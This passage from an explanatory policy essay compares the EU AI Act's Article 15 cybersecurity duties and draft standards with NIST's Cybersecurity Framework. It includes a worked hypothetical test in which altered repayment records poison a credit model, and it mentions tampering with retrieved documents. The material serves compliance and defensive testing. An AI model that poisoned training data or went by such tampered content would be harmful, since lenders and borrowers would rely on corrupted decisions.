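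CEN and CENELEC, which are writing most of these standards, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared.

The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is still a draft. CEN-CENELEC opened it to comment in May (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026), and its catalogue lists a forecast publication date of 12 January 2027. Even if the standard is published on that date, providers of Annex III systems will have less than 11 months to apply it. Applying it will not give them a presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it.

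ETSI, a third European standards body, has already finished a standard on the same subject. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), or EN 304 223, has 13 principles covering an AI system's life from design to disposal. It includes generative AI, and a companion document explains how to assess conformance. The standard's references include NIST's AI RMF and attack taxonomy, but not the CSF. A provider can use the standard to improve security and support its own case for compliance, but should not expect a presumption of conformity from it, because Estonia's catalogue entry for the standard links it to no directive or regulation.

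Data poisoning illustrates how a legal requirement could be turned into a test. Suppose a vendor trains a credit model on 200,000 past loans and wants to know what would happen if a criminal altered the repayment records.

| Step | Source | What the vendor does |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Article 15(5) | Identifies data poisoning as a threat to the model |
| Measures | Draft standard, clause 10.1 | Compares repayment records with the bank's payment ledger before training |
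| Test | Clause 11.4 | Alters records in a copy of the data and trains a second model on it |
| Pass or fail | Clause 11.9 | Compares the models' decisions with a limit chosen in advance |
| Evidence | Clause 12.6 | Records the measures, the test and the result |

The testers change 1,000 records, or 0.5%, so that borrowers who defaulted while working for one fictitious employer appear to have repaid. They then give both models the same 1,000 risky applications naming that employer. The clean model approves 120 and the poisoned one approves 430. If the limit is 20 extra approvals, the poisoned model fails. After the vendor adds the ledger check, which removes most of the altered records, the retrained model approves 131 and passes.

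A CSF user could run the same test, but no Subcategory would lead them to it as directly. The result still depends on the testers' assumptions. An attacker who could alter both the repayment records and the ledger would defeat the check.

The draft's definition of data poisoning also includes tampering with documents that a system retrieves while running, so it would cover the hospital's leaflet. However, the draft's treatment of generative AI looks thin. The clause on threats to generative models takes up about one page, compared with about 11 for the other threats.

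### Separate duties on organisations

Europe also regulates the organisations that use these products. The NIS2 directive, which member states write into national law, requires most large and medium-sized organisations in sectors such as energy and health to manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and to report significant incidents. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has set more detailed rules for banks, including tests of their systems and oversight of technology suppliers.

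A bank that buys a credit model has duties under DORA, while the vendor has duties under the AI Act. Article 15 of the AI Act does not cover the bank's fraud model, but DORA still requires the bank to manage that model's risks as part of its technology.

### Comparison with the CSF

| Question | CSF | Article 15 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the duty? | The organisation that adopts the framework, with no legal duty unless another rule or contract creates one | Mainly the provider, with supporting duties for the deployer |
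| Is there a minimum? | No, each organisation sets its own target | Yes, an "appropriate" level that standards are meant to make specific |
| Who checks? | The organisation itself, unless a regulator, customer or auditor steps in | The provider for most Annex III systems and an outside body for many medical devices, with authorities able to investigate later |
| How quickly can the text change? | NIST can revise it without legislation, but its main versions date from 2014, 2018 and 2024 | Legislators must amend the Act, and standards can take years |

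Although the EU's requirements are legally binding, they change how systems are checked less than might be expected. The vendor of a credit model can assess its own system and put it on the market without outside testing. For medical devices, the checks are closer to the FDA's review before sale. A provider that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower ceilings for small companies. The fines give providers a reason to take their own assessments seriously, as long as authorities have the staff to find bad assessments.

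Legislators can also move quickly when they have to. The Commission proposed the omnibus on 19 November 2025, as Dhiman notes, and its postponement of the requirements was in force about eight months later. NIST's draft Profile needs no legislation, but it has been unfinished for a year.

### The case for binding suppliers

Buyers cannot see inside most of the models they use, and the experiment by Alber and colleagues showed that standard tests may miss a poisoned model. The supplier can much more easily check where the data came from and run the test described above.

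Making the supplier responsible also avoids repeated work. If 300 hospitals buy the same scan reader, one thorough test by its maker can protect all of them, including small hospitals that could not have negotiated for such a test. The law requires the provider to tell deployers what level of cybersecurity it tested for. An American hospital could ask a vendor that sells in Europe for the same information.

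This is a good argument for a legal duty on suppliers, but buyers still need to do their own work. A supplier cannot know that a hospital has connected its assistant to an account that can change every record.

### Late standards, missing measures and ageing certificates

Because of the delay, a company designing a credit model now must either guess what the final standard will require or build first and adapt later. The *Conformity assessment guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, offers recommendations in the meantime, but they are not legally binding.

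According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two bodies can save time by skipping the final vote on a draft that gets a positive result in the comment stage and deferring comments to the next version. If they did this with prEN 18282, they could publish the standard with a serious gap that an expert had already found.

Outsiders also have limited influence over the drafting. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in November, although the inquiry found no maladministration, according to the case record published with the European Commission's (2026) reply. Reading the draft can also cost money. The German edition, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), starts at €149.80, while the CSF is free to download.

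Measurement is a harder problem than the timetable. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues find legal and technical shortcomings in Article 15 and want to bring its terms closer to those of machine learning research. Researchers use "robustness" for a model's resistance to both accidents and attacks, which the Act treats separately. A vendor could therefore cite a good "robustness" score from tests with blurred images even if nobody had tested the model against deliberate attacks.

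Under the Act, the Commission must encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, but the passage setting this out does not mention cybersecurity (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). Without agreed measures, two honest testers could reach opposite conclusions about the credit model if one altered 0.5% of the records and the other altered 5%. A standard could prevent this by specifying, for each type of system, how much access testers should assume an attacker has and how much effort they should assume the attacker makes. CEN and CENELEC at least include a clause on what testers should assume an attacker knows.

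A passed test also becomes weaker evidence of security as attackers learn. ETSI (2026) states that audits at a single point in time are "no longer sufficient" for AI systems that keep changing, and offers a method for automated, continuing assessment. The Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale and to reassess them after a substantial modification. However, a new attack would not trigger a reassessment, because it does not modify the system. CEN and CENELEC concede in their draft that no measures can stop every attack, which is consistent with NIST's proof about fixed guardrails. They also let providers use alternatives to techniques that are not reasonably attainable, if the providers justify the alternatives in writing.

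These objections are stronger against relying on certificates than against making suppliers responsible. A law can require a supplier to keep testing and to fix the flaws it finds, even if no single test result proves the model is secure.

### Using CSF work as evidence

A company could reuse much of its CSF work to comply with the AI Act, but could not present a CSF Profile as proof of compliance. Dhiman proposes keeping one set of controls and evidence for the AI RMF, ISO 42001 and the Act, and warns that voluntary certification cannot replace legal conformity. Dhiman does not cover the CSF, but the same reasoning applies to it.

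Take a bank that builds its own credit model. Its technical documentation under the Act must describe the cybersecurity measures in place, and several CSF records would help:

- access reviews for the training server (PR.AA-05);
- an inventory of the training data and its sources (ID.AM-07);
- reports from attack tests and the changes that followed (ID.IM-02);
- plans for containing an incident (RS.MI-01).

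These records would be especially useful because CEN and CENELEC leave conventional security out of their AI standard, on the assumption that other safeguards protect the servers and accounts. A company can use the CSF to help organise those safeguards.

The bank would still have to add evidence about the model's declared accuracy, its resistance to poisoning and evasion, the limits it had to meet, and the exact version tested. The bank might state in a CSF Profile that it tests its systems for weaknesses every year, but an authority investigating the credit model would need to see that the bank had tested this particular model, along with the results.

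If the bank bought the model instead, its own CSF records would contain little about how the vendor trained it. The vendor would have to supply that evidence, which the bank could also use for GV.SC-06, the CSF outcome on checking suppliers before signing a contract.
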